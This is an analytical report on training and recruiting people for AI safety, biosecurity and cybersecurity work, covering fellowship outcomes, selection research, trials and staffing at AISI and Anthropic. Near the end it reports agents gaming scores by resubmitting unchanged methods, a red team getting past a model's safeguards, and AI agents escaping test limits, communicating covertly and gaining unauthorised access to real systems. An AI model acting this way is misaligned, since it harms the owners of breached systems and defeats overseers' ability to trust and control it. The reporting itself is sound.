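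In the second approach, which BlueDot called a startup studio, staff first spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic and interviewed more than 50 experts. They then looked for experienced entrepreneurs whose skills fitted the work, and prepared a personal pitch for each that covered the threat, possible funding and experts who could help. BlueDot said other AI safety incubators mostly recruit junior people before studying a problem in depth.

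Starting with the problem makes sense for respirators, because someone who knows manufacturing may never have thought about engineered pandemics, but it is slow and expensive per recruit. The early figures cover only the founders BlueDot attracted and the money it gave out. A better test would be how many projects still exist after three years and whether any government or company has bought what they make.

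### Routes into biosecurity and cybersecurity

Outside AI safety, many programmes train people who already have a profession or a job. Johns Hopkins's Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) is a part-time fellowship whose members meet for workshops and visits while working elsewhere. A military doctor might get to know a vaccine developer and a health ministry official she could call in an outbreak. Most fellows already had jobs when they joined, so the employment rate of ELBI's graduates would be a poor measure of its value.

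Field epidemiology training resembles an apprenticeship. Health agencies in many countries run such programmes, often with support from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Trainees learn some statistics and outbreak investigation in class, but spend most of their time investigating real diseases under a supervisor. The advanced programmes last about two years, and their graduates can start work as soon as an outbreak begins. A country can train only as many people as its experienced epidemiologists can supervise, and AI safety organisations face the same limit.

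The US government's CyberCorps scholarship covers tuition for a cybersecurity degree and pays students a stipend. In return, they agree to work in government for as long as they held the scholarship. If a graduate doesn't complete the service, the scholarship becomes a loan. The programme gives agencies recruits they might otherwise lose to better-paid private jobs, but it only works if the agencies can hire. When the federal government froze hiring in 2025, some graduates could not find federal posts and faced having to repay their scholarships.

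Retention figures for such a scheme can also mislead if they are measured before graduates' service obligations end. A graduate who owes two years of service and is still in government after 18 months has mainly shown that she doesn't want to repay the money. The share who remain a year after their obligation ends would be a better sign that graduates want to work in government.

| Threat | Established routes | Work with few or no routes |
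|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Medicine, public health, field epidemiology | Testing AI models for biological risks, preparing stockpiles of protective equipment |
| AI-enabled cyber attacks | Degrees, certificates, junior security posts, CyberCorps | Protecting AI companies' models, securing small utilities |
| Concentration of power | Law, audit, economics and journalism, with some policy fellowships | Detecting secret loyalties, overseeing government use of AI |

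Some of these gaps are starting to close. MATS now has tracks in biosecurity and systems security, but it trains researchers, while organisations such as water companies need staff who can install patches. Training routes are weakest for work on preventing concentration of power. Lawyers can study public law at university and AI policy in a fellowship, but no regular programme seems to prepare them to inspect a defence ministry's AI contracts.

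### What programmes report about their graduates

In a job advertisement updated in August, MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) said that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows still worked in AI alignment. MATS's call for winter applicants says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. The second share may be lower only because it includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find work. MATS doesn't say in either place whether it counts fellows on MATS-funded extensions, or people doing independent research on grants, as working in the field.

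MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The difference matters because independent researchers, even if their work is excellent, haven't filled a vacancy at AISI and may have no supervisor. One respondent wrote that short-term grants had proved too stressful.

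Only 72 alumni answered, 46% of those eligible, which implies about 157 eligible alumni. The true share working on alignment would be 36% if none of the others did and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, and MATS can look up many careers online, but the range shows how much a survey percentage depends on who replies.

BlueDot Impact's figures are harder to interpret. In 2025, it said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees had "high-impact jobs" at organisations such as Anthropic and AISI. It didn't define "high-impact" or say how many trainees already had such jobs when they enrolled. A 20% share could be impressive for a free course that anyone might take out of curiosity, but disappointing if many trainees already worked in the field.

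A compilation of alumni records from several fellowships also gave a share of about 80%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* advises caution about this figure and argues that the true share for fellowships near the end of the route is unlikely to be much higher. Short or remote programmes could do worse, because their participants give up less to take part. A programme that admits less committed people may also lose more of them, but it has a better chance of changing what they do.

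### Why a placement rate is not an effect

Two hypothetical programmes illustrate the difference between a placement rate and a counterfactual effect. Programme A admits experienced applicants who already want to work in AI safety, while Programme B admits people from other professions who have barely considered it.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 100 |
| In the field two years later | 80 | 30 |
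| Would have been there without the programme | 65 | 5 |
| Difference the programme made | 15 | 25 |

Programme B brought more people into the field, although Programme A would look far better in an advertisement. A donor who wanted to add people to the field but saw only the first two rows would wrongly fund Programme A.

Even the last row may overstate the programme's effect, because a graduate can take a job that someone else would have done equally well. If that happened in 10 of Programme A's 15 cases, the field would have gained five workers. At $40,000 per participant, slightly less than MATS's current stipend and standard computing budget for one fellow, the programme would have spent $50,000 for each graduate in the field, about $267,000 for each graduate who would not otherwise have entered it, and $800,000 for each worker the field gained.

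This calculation leaves out some benefits. If Programme A also helped the other 65 people start six months sooner, that could add 32.5 years of work, provided they didn't take jobs from other candidates. The programme may also make them better researchers, and employers may save weeks of searching because it has already tested its graduates. Even a programme that didn't increase the number of people in the field could be worth its cost if it filled jobs faster with better-suited people. Such a programme should measure hiring time and performance as well as placements.

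### Three attempts to estimate the difference

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 68% said they had published alignment research during or since the fellowship, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Asked about their publications, 78% of respondents said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. On timing, 10% thought the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

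The 78% is a weak estimate because someone who saw only a 20% chance that a paper would never have appeared could truthfully answer "possibly". People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and those who enjoyed a fellowship may give it too much credit. The answers are better evidence that MATS influenced what its fellows wrote than that it brought them into the field.

In the same survey, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field, but they might still have lacked a mentor, an office and somewhere to live in Berkeley. Alumni had previously said they would accept a lower stipend, and MATS (2024) cut the rate for its next winter programme from $40 to $30 an hour.

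Some respondents reported drawbacks. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another felt out of place in the field afterwards. By contrast, an alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. If that is right, one fellow's organisation may have mattered more than dozens of ordinary placements, which would not be visible in an average.

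BlueDot staff judged from applications that 18 of the 342 people admitted to its 2022 alignment course already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, they counted 123, using a survey and a search of people's online profiles. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had either planned something else or had no career plans, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

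The placement rate was therefore 36%, but the number of people BlueDot thought it had probably brought into the field was at most 20, or 6%. The course cost £440 per student and about £150,000 in total, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. That is cheap even if only half of them changed direction because of the course, but it excludes the hundreds of hours participants spent studying and the fellowships some needed afterwards. The true effect could be lower, because BlueDot was judging its own course, or higher, because some of the 85 might have lost interest without it.

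AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects for several weeks, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with the career histories of 101 participants, and considered whether those who became more involved in research would have done so anyway. It estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is close to BlueDot's 6%, although the programmes differ and neither estimate had a comparison group. Both are far below the 80% that MATS reports, mainly because the MATS figure measures something different.

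### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

The obvious next step is to compare the careers of applicants who just missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. Programmes already score applicants and have their contact details. If those just above and below the cutoff were equally promising, a later difference in their careers would probably come from the programme. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, doesn't require a programme to reject anyone it would otherwise admit. None of the main AI safety programmes seems to have published such a comparison.

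MATS's own data suggest that applicants near the cutoff may be quite similar. In three earlier rounds, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no connection with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most of those admitted had high scores, which leaves little variation to compare. Final decisions also depend on which mentors want an applicant, so MATS would have to compare people who applied to the same mentors.

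One round would be too small for a precise answer. Suppose MATS followed 60 fellows near the cutoff and 60 people from the waiting list, and after 18 months found 80% of the fellows and 65% of the waiting-list group in the field. The 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. With three rounds and 180 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 9 points. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so it could enrol that many people in a year, but it would then have to wait 18 months for the last results. Smaller programmes would need to pool their data to reach those numbers.

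Some people who miss a place at MATS join another fellowship, and some reapply and get in. Comparing fellows with them would show what MATS adds beyond the next best opportunity, but not what would happen if all fellowships disappeared. The estimate would also apply mainly to people near the cutoff. The strongest fellows might gain more because they can do more with a good mentor, or less because another mentor would have taken them. A randomised trial would have some of the same problems, and mentors who volunteer their time might refuse to take fellows chosen by lottery.

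To learn whether employers could have filled the same jobs with other people, a programme would have to ask the hiring managers, because even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show this. When an employer hires one of the programme's graduates, the programme could ask who the second choice was, how much worse that person seemed, and whether the employer would have hired them or left the post empty. Answering would take a few minutes, and the answers would be more reliable on the day of the hire than two years later.

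## What trials show about training, selection and AI assistance

Researchers have tested training and AI tools in randomised trials and other controlled studies, but rarely on people who defend against engineered pandemics, AI-enabled attacks or concentration of power. Most subjects were students, hospital employees, low-wage workers and software developers, so applying the results to defenders takes some care.

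### Cybersecurity training

Glas and colleagues redesigned an exercise that a commercial security operations centre was using to train its most junior analysts, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The exercise took place on a cyber range, a simulated network where people practise handling attacks. The new version added structured feedback, more support for beginners and some competition. The researchers randomly assigned 144 students from cybersecurity courses at two universities to the old or new version. Students on the new version learned about as much as those on the old one in less time, and had a better learning experience.

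Both groups trained, so the trial measured the effect of the redesign rather than of the exercise itself. The time saved is still useful if experienced analysts have to run the training. But the subjects were students, and they took a knowledge test, which can't show whether they would catch more intruders at work.

Some studies have no comparison group. In *EduSOC* (2026), students in three university classes answered ten knowledge questions before and after a 90-minute simulation of a security operations centre. A higher second score could come from the simulation or from answering similar questions twice.

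In the largest experiment on phishing training, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 ordinary staff at a large healthcare organisation. It was one of only two studies to assign training at random, according to UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Employees who had recently taken the yearly security course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who hadn't. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reported that training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7% overall. About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging, according to HR Dive.

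These employees hadn't asked for the lesson and had other work to do, so the result is a poor guide to how well a five-week course that people compete to join would work. It is more useful for deciding how employers should measure training, because a hospital that counted completed courses would have recorded thousands of trained employees even though security had barely improved.

### Job training linked to employers

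The most encouraging trials come from outside security. Sectoral employment programmes screen applicants, train them for jobs in a particular industry and help with practical problems that might stop them finishing. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined randomised evaluations of these programmes for low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* reports, from a review of four studies covering nine programmes, that the gains lasted wherever researchers had followed participants for longer.

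These results support training people for security jobs at hospitals and utilities, provided those employers have funded posts. They are weaker evidence for AI safety fellowships, because participants earned more by moving into better-paid industries and occupations, whereas a software engineer who joins a safety nonprofit may take a pay cut. The programmes also chose applicants who seemed able to benefit, so the same training might do less for people who fail the screening.

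Even a well-run trial can overstate how many workers a field gains, because it doesn't count the people who would otherwise have got the same jobs. This matters most in AI safety research, where junior applicants already outnumber posts.

Field epidemiology programmes also have close links with employers, but earnings gains among low-wage workers are a poor predictor of how well epidemiology trainees would handle a pandemic.

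### How well selection tests predict performance

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a selection test by its correlation with later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the test is no better than choosing at random, and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of these correlations in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that selection tests are still useful but considerably less accurate than psychologists had thought.

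Sackett and colleagues disagreed with earlier researchers about a statistical correction. As with MATS's coding test, a test can seem less accurate than it is when researchers can check it only on the high scorers who got in, so earlier researchers adjusted the correlations upwards. But in many of the underlying studies, researchers had tested people already in the job, whom the employer hadn't necessarily chosen with that test. Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment was usually too large for such studies and that researchers should leave it out unless they had good evidence for it.

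Their revised estimate was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. It was 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability and only 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interviews may therefore be the best single predictor, a place that psychologists had long given to cognitive ability, according to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*

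*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the reasons for leaving out the correction. Other critics objected that the new estimate for cognitive ability did not account for differences in job complexity. If the critics are right, some tests are more accurate than the revised figures suggest, which would matter particularly for research jobs. The dispute doesn't affect the practical case for structured interviews, which cost little more than unstructured ones and are feasible even for a very small organisation.

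### Who gets in when 3% are admitted

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a fellowship with 60 places, and everyone offered a place accepts. The programme ranks applicants by a score that correlates 0.4 with how well they would later perform, about as accurate as a structured interview, and admits the top 60 (3%). Suppose also that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell-shaped distribution and average performance rises in a straight line with the score, with equal scatter around the line.

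To be in the top 3% on either measure, someone must be at least 1.88 standard deviations above the average. The share of the best 3% who get in is then:

P(score > 1.88 and performance > 1.88) / 0.03 ≈ 0.147

The programme admits about nine of the 60 applicants who would perform best, or about one in seven. The table shows how this share changes with the accuracy of the score and the number of places.

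| Correlation with later performance | Share of the best 3% admitted, with places for 3% | Share of the best 3% admitted, with places for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 3% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 54% |

The programme still selects better than a lottery, which would admit about two of the best 60 applicants. About 84% of the people it chooses would do better than the median applicant. But rejection is weak evidence that the other 1,940 lack ability, and employers who require a prestigious fellowship will miss most of the best candidates.

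Combining tests helps somewhat. If the programme averaged two scores that each correlated 0.4 with performance and 0.3 with each other, the average would correlate about 0.5 with performance, and the programme would admit about 20% of the best 3%. Several fellowships can together find more of these people if they use different tests, because fellowships that all look for the same kind of CV will tend to reject the same people.

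The real figure for AI safety could be higher or lower, because most studies of selection cover established occupations, where a supervisor can compare many people doing similar work. AI safety researchers are harder to rate because their best ideas may take years to prove useful.

### AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on demanding biology tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

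The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers included all participants. Combining the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They had expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a modest one.

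Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense because manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. The trial had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how much of a teacher's work AI could do.

AI may help beginners much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. On this evidence, AI could shorten training sooner for people who analyse sequences than for laboratory technicians.

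Hong and colleagues used mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Both the models and people's skill in using them may have improved since, so the result is a poor guide to what novices could do in late 2026.

### AI agents as researchers

Two studies from summer 2026 gave research tasks to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used problems with measurable answers. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, which makes the model. Teams of five AI agents tried to train faults such as deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks out of small models. They proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

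For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long at $4 an hour each would cost about $130, excluding computing hardware, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

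The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly lucky. A fairer test would give people the same feedback and computing time. Chen and colleagues also found that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction, a result that doesn't depend on the comparison with people. For problems with a reliable score, even an experienced researcher's sense of where to start may add little.

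People still had to choose the faults and the tests. The agents also needed watching, because AI monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on problems that had no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper answering each question, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

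The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither spent half its budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

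Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues also plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, but even those are no longer the newest models. The results are better evidence of which part of research AI learned last than of how long people will remain better at it.

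### What happens to checking

Most defensive work takes place inside organisations, where somebody has to approve what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal to double the number of code changes each developer completed. It reached the goal ten months later, although the study's main estimate of the gain from AI itself is smaller, at about 1.5 times.

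The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310 changes, compared with 39 of the original 100, so they did a larger amount of careful work, but it covered a much smaller share of the total.

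The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop sharply. This is weaker evidence about security, because a flaw can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after allowing for their size. He et al. found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. AI reviewers also leave some work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid.

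The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and it had generous budgets and many new projects, so other employers may gain less. Developers used Cursor and Claude Code during a period that included the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. Newer models might ease the burden by making fewer mistakes, or add to it by producing more code.

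### Does junior work disappear while judgement grows scarcer?

Managers who hire for AI safety expect to need fewer people for junior technical work, and these studies make that plausible. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed engineering work that makes up much of a junior researcher's job. But an employer can automate a task without eliminating the job. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by 27% among developers below senior level and by 42% among senior engineers, though the difference could be due to chance. Managers' output rose most, by about 86%, as some of them started writing code again. The researchers measured output but not hiring, so they can't show whether the company later hired fewer juniors.

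The evidence that checking becomes scarcer is stronger, at least while AI output grows faster than the number of qualified reviewers. Open-source maintainers face the same problem when they receive more AI-generated reports of flaws than they can handle. Whether the scarcity lasts depends on how far people can trust AI to do the checking. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers when the agents asked for a final internal review, but both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

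"Judgement" also covers several skills, and AI is weaker at some than others. Chen and colleagues' agents didn't need an expert to suggest a method once they had a score to improve. People were still better at deciding what the score should measure and noticing that an answer was inadequate. AI models can already finish long cyber tasks by themselves in AISI's tests, and cyber attacks usually have a clear measure of success. Attackers may therefore benefit from automation sooner than the people who have to decide whether a hospital's defences are good enough.

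Training programmes therefore have good reason to teach people to design tests and find faults in AI output. It is less clear whether people can learn these skills without first doing the junior work themselves. An employer could test this by randomly assigning half its new analysts to investigate alerts by hand for three months and the other half to supervise an AI agent. It could then plant errors in the agent's reports and see which group caught more.

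## What happened when governments and companies hired, lost or moved staff

Governments and companies that need defenders quickly can't wait for trial results. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an institute to test advanced AI. It had to compete for staff with the companies whose models it would test, because many people with the right skills already worked for them.

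### Hiring AI researchers into the British government

AISI put its technical staff at over 30 in an early description and at more than 100 in a later one, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. A New York Times report from May 2026, reprinted as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives roughly 100 employees in all. That total is consistent with AISI's later figure only if the newspaper left out most of the non-technical staff. McAleese's estimate of 50 technical staff in September 2025 was either too low or soon out of date.

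The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries to compete for researchers. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, lists five levels of pay, outside the usual framework for the government's digital staff. The last column of the table applies the employer's 28.97% pension contribution only to the base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
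|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

At the top level, an allowance makes up nearly half the salary. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Sub Team Lead* advertisement listed the same total salaries but with lower base salaries. Base salaries had risen by August, which raised pensions slightly but left total salaries unchanged.

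Only senior leaders at the institute can earn more than £145,000. The Star reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Anyone who holds shares in an AI company and wants to test its models for a government faces the same conflict, though few have as much money at stake.

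The pay ceiling seems to come from what the government is willing to pay a public employee, not from a lack of money, and a larger grant wouldn't change it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. Paying 100 people the top salary plus pension would cost about £17 million, or about a quarter of the budget. Doubling the salaries of the ten most senior researchers would cost about £1.5 million more.

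Former AISI adviser Peter Wallich said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. AISI got round some of these obstacles by piloting "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight.

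His complaint about standard panels seems to conflict with the research on selection, in which structured interviews were perhaps the best single predictor of performance. Both could be right, because a fixed set of questions helps only if the people scoring the answers understand them. A panel of generalist civil servants may not be able to tell a good answer about attacking AI safeguards from one that is merely fluent. AISI's own process still has a lot of structure, with up to six stages for team-lead applicants, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a final interview with senior leaders.

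### What the institute achieved, and who left

AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star. Its red team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies to fix.

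AISI's influence on ministers is easy to trace. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is much harder to tell whether AISI has made the world safer. It can't force companies to fix anything, and they don't tell it how they train their best models.

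Several leaders of the AI Security Institute left their posts in 2026. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ and was replaced by Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California to start a nonprofit.

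None of them blamed pay. Leung cited personal circumstances and Irving his family, while Beaumont had been filling the post temporarily. People often leave awkward reasons out of public statements, but Irving also called AISI his favourite job so far and thought working in government had become easier as the institute produced results. He will keep advising AISI, so it will retain some of his experience.

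AISI doesn't seem to publish a turnover rate for the rest of its staff. If people join planning to stay only a few years, turnover will be high even when everyone is happy. With 100 technical staff who stay two and a half years on average, AISI would have to recruit 40 a year to stay the same size. Some of those who leave continue to help the field. Wallich now runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and the training he developed with a colleague at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants.

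Senior researchers are probably the hardest to replace. In his farewell, Irving asked experienced research directors to take over his job. On 12 October the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings, including an open call for research directors. At least four of the eight were expressions of interest, which invite people to get in touch without promising a vacancy. Employers use these when they would make room for the right person, so the number of listings is a poor guide to the number of empty posts.

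AISI is good evidence that a government can recruit strong technical staff for far less than AI companies pay. Other countries may find it harder. AISI started early, had the prime minister's backing and could offer researchers access to unreleased models. A second or third institute would recruit from the same small group with less to offer.

### More money for the same people

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the salaries above, that would pay 100 people at the top level for about seven years, although AISI also spends money on computing and research grants.

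The same budget created several new employers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, £70 million for a centre that will track weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. It also mentions a new centre for AI and cybersecurity in Manchester.

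The agentic security unit will need investigators who can work out what an AI agent did and why. AISI was already looking for them in August, when it asked to hear from researchers with ideas about the forensics of future agents. Companies want them too, and judging by the AI Workforce Consortium's figures, the occupation barely exists. The unit was set up to help AISI, but it could draw staff away from AISI unless the government trains people for the work.

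Ministers are also giving AISI more to do. Burnham asked it to publish details of new international standards, and offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Researchers drafting standards for a G20 meeting have less time to test models.

### Losing experienced staff in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year. AISI's budget is almost nine times as large. If an evaluator cost $200,000 a year, the centre's whole budget would pay for 50, with nothing left for computers, so better recruitment couldn't make up the difference with AISI.

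Elsewhere in the federal government, the problem has been keeping people. CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) both lost staff in 2025, while hiring efforts such as the US Tech Force tried to bring technologists into government. New recruits can't directly replace the people who left. Suppose an agency loses 30 outbreak investigators with ten years' experience each and hires 30 graduates. Its headcount is unchanged, but it has lost 300 years of experience. If each experienced investigator can supervise three trainees, the agency also needs ten who stayed to supervise the graduates.

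The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service relies on supervisors to train outbreak investigators. If a cut spared every trainee but removed their supervisors, most of the harm would come a few years later, when the agency needed people to lead a response.

Cuts can also make an agency less attractive to potential applicants. Public employers usually pay less than private ones but offer more job security. Students had reason to doubt that security after the 2025 hiring freeze left some CyberCorps graduates without federal jobs. Agencies may now have to pay more to recruit these students, or accept applicants with fewer alternatives.

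### Anthropic's 150 engineers

*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

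A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, nearly four months before Anthropic reported the incidents, and most teams had finished by early summer. Some coverage made the move look like a response to the incidents by describing it in the present tense. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said it "is reallocating" resources.

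Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more autonomous agents than the existing controls could handle. The company paused most new product features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

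If all 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, they did 25 to 38 person-years of work. Recruiting outsiders to do the same work in that time would have been nearly impossible, since many would still have been working out their notice when the effort ended. Yet Anthropic asked for security skills in nearly half of its postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, so a company can evidently be short of security specialists even when plenty of its staff can do security work.

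The tasks help explain this. Staff and automated accounts lost unneeded access to model weights and customer data. Computing clusters began to block outgoing traffic by default, internal services had to verify each other's identity, and teams retired old configurations. An engineer who built a service knows which connections it needs. For much of this work, familiarity with Anthropic's systems was therefore probably more useful than years of experience catching hackers, although specialists still had to decide what needed doing.

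Part of the shortage was therefore a matter of priorities, since Anthropic already had the people and could use them once it accepted slower product development. But a water company with one computer technician has nobody to move. Anthropic hasn't published its criteria or an outside assessment of the work, so it is unclear how much the engineers improved its security.

### What the reassignment missed

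The July incidents happened in a part of the operation that the reassignment had largely left out. An outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents. It admits that its hardening work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. More engineers would have helped only if they had been assigned to evaluations.

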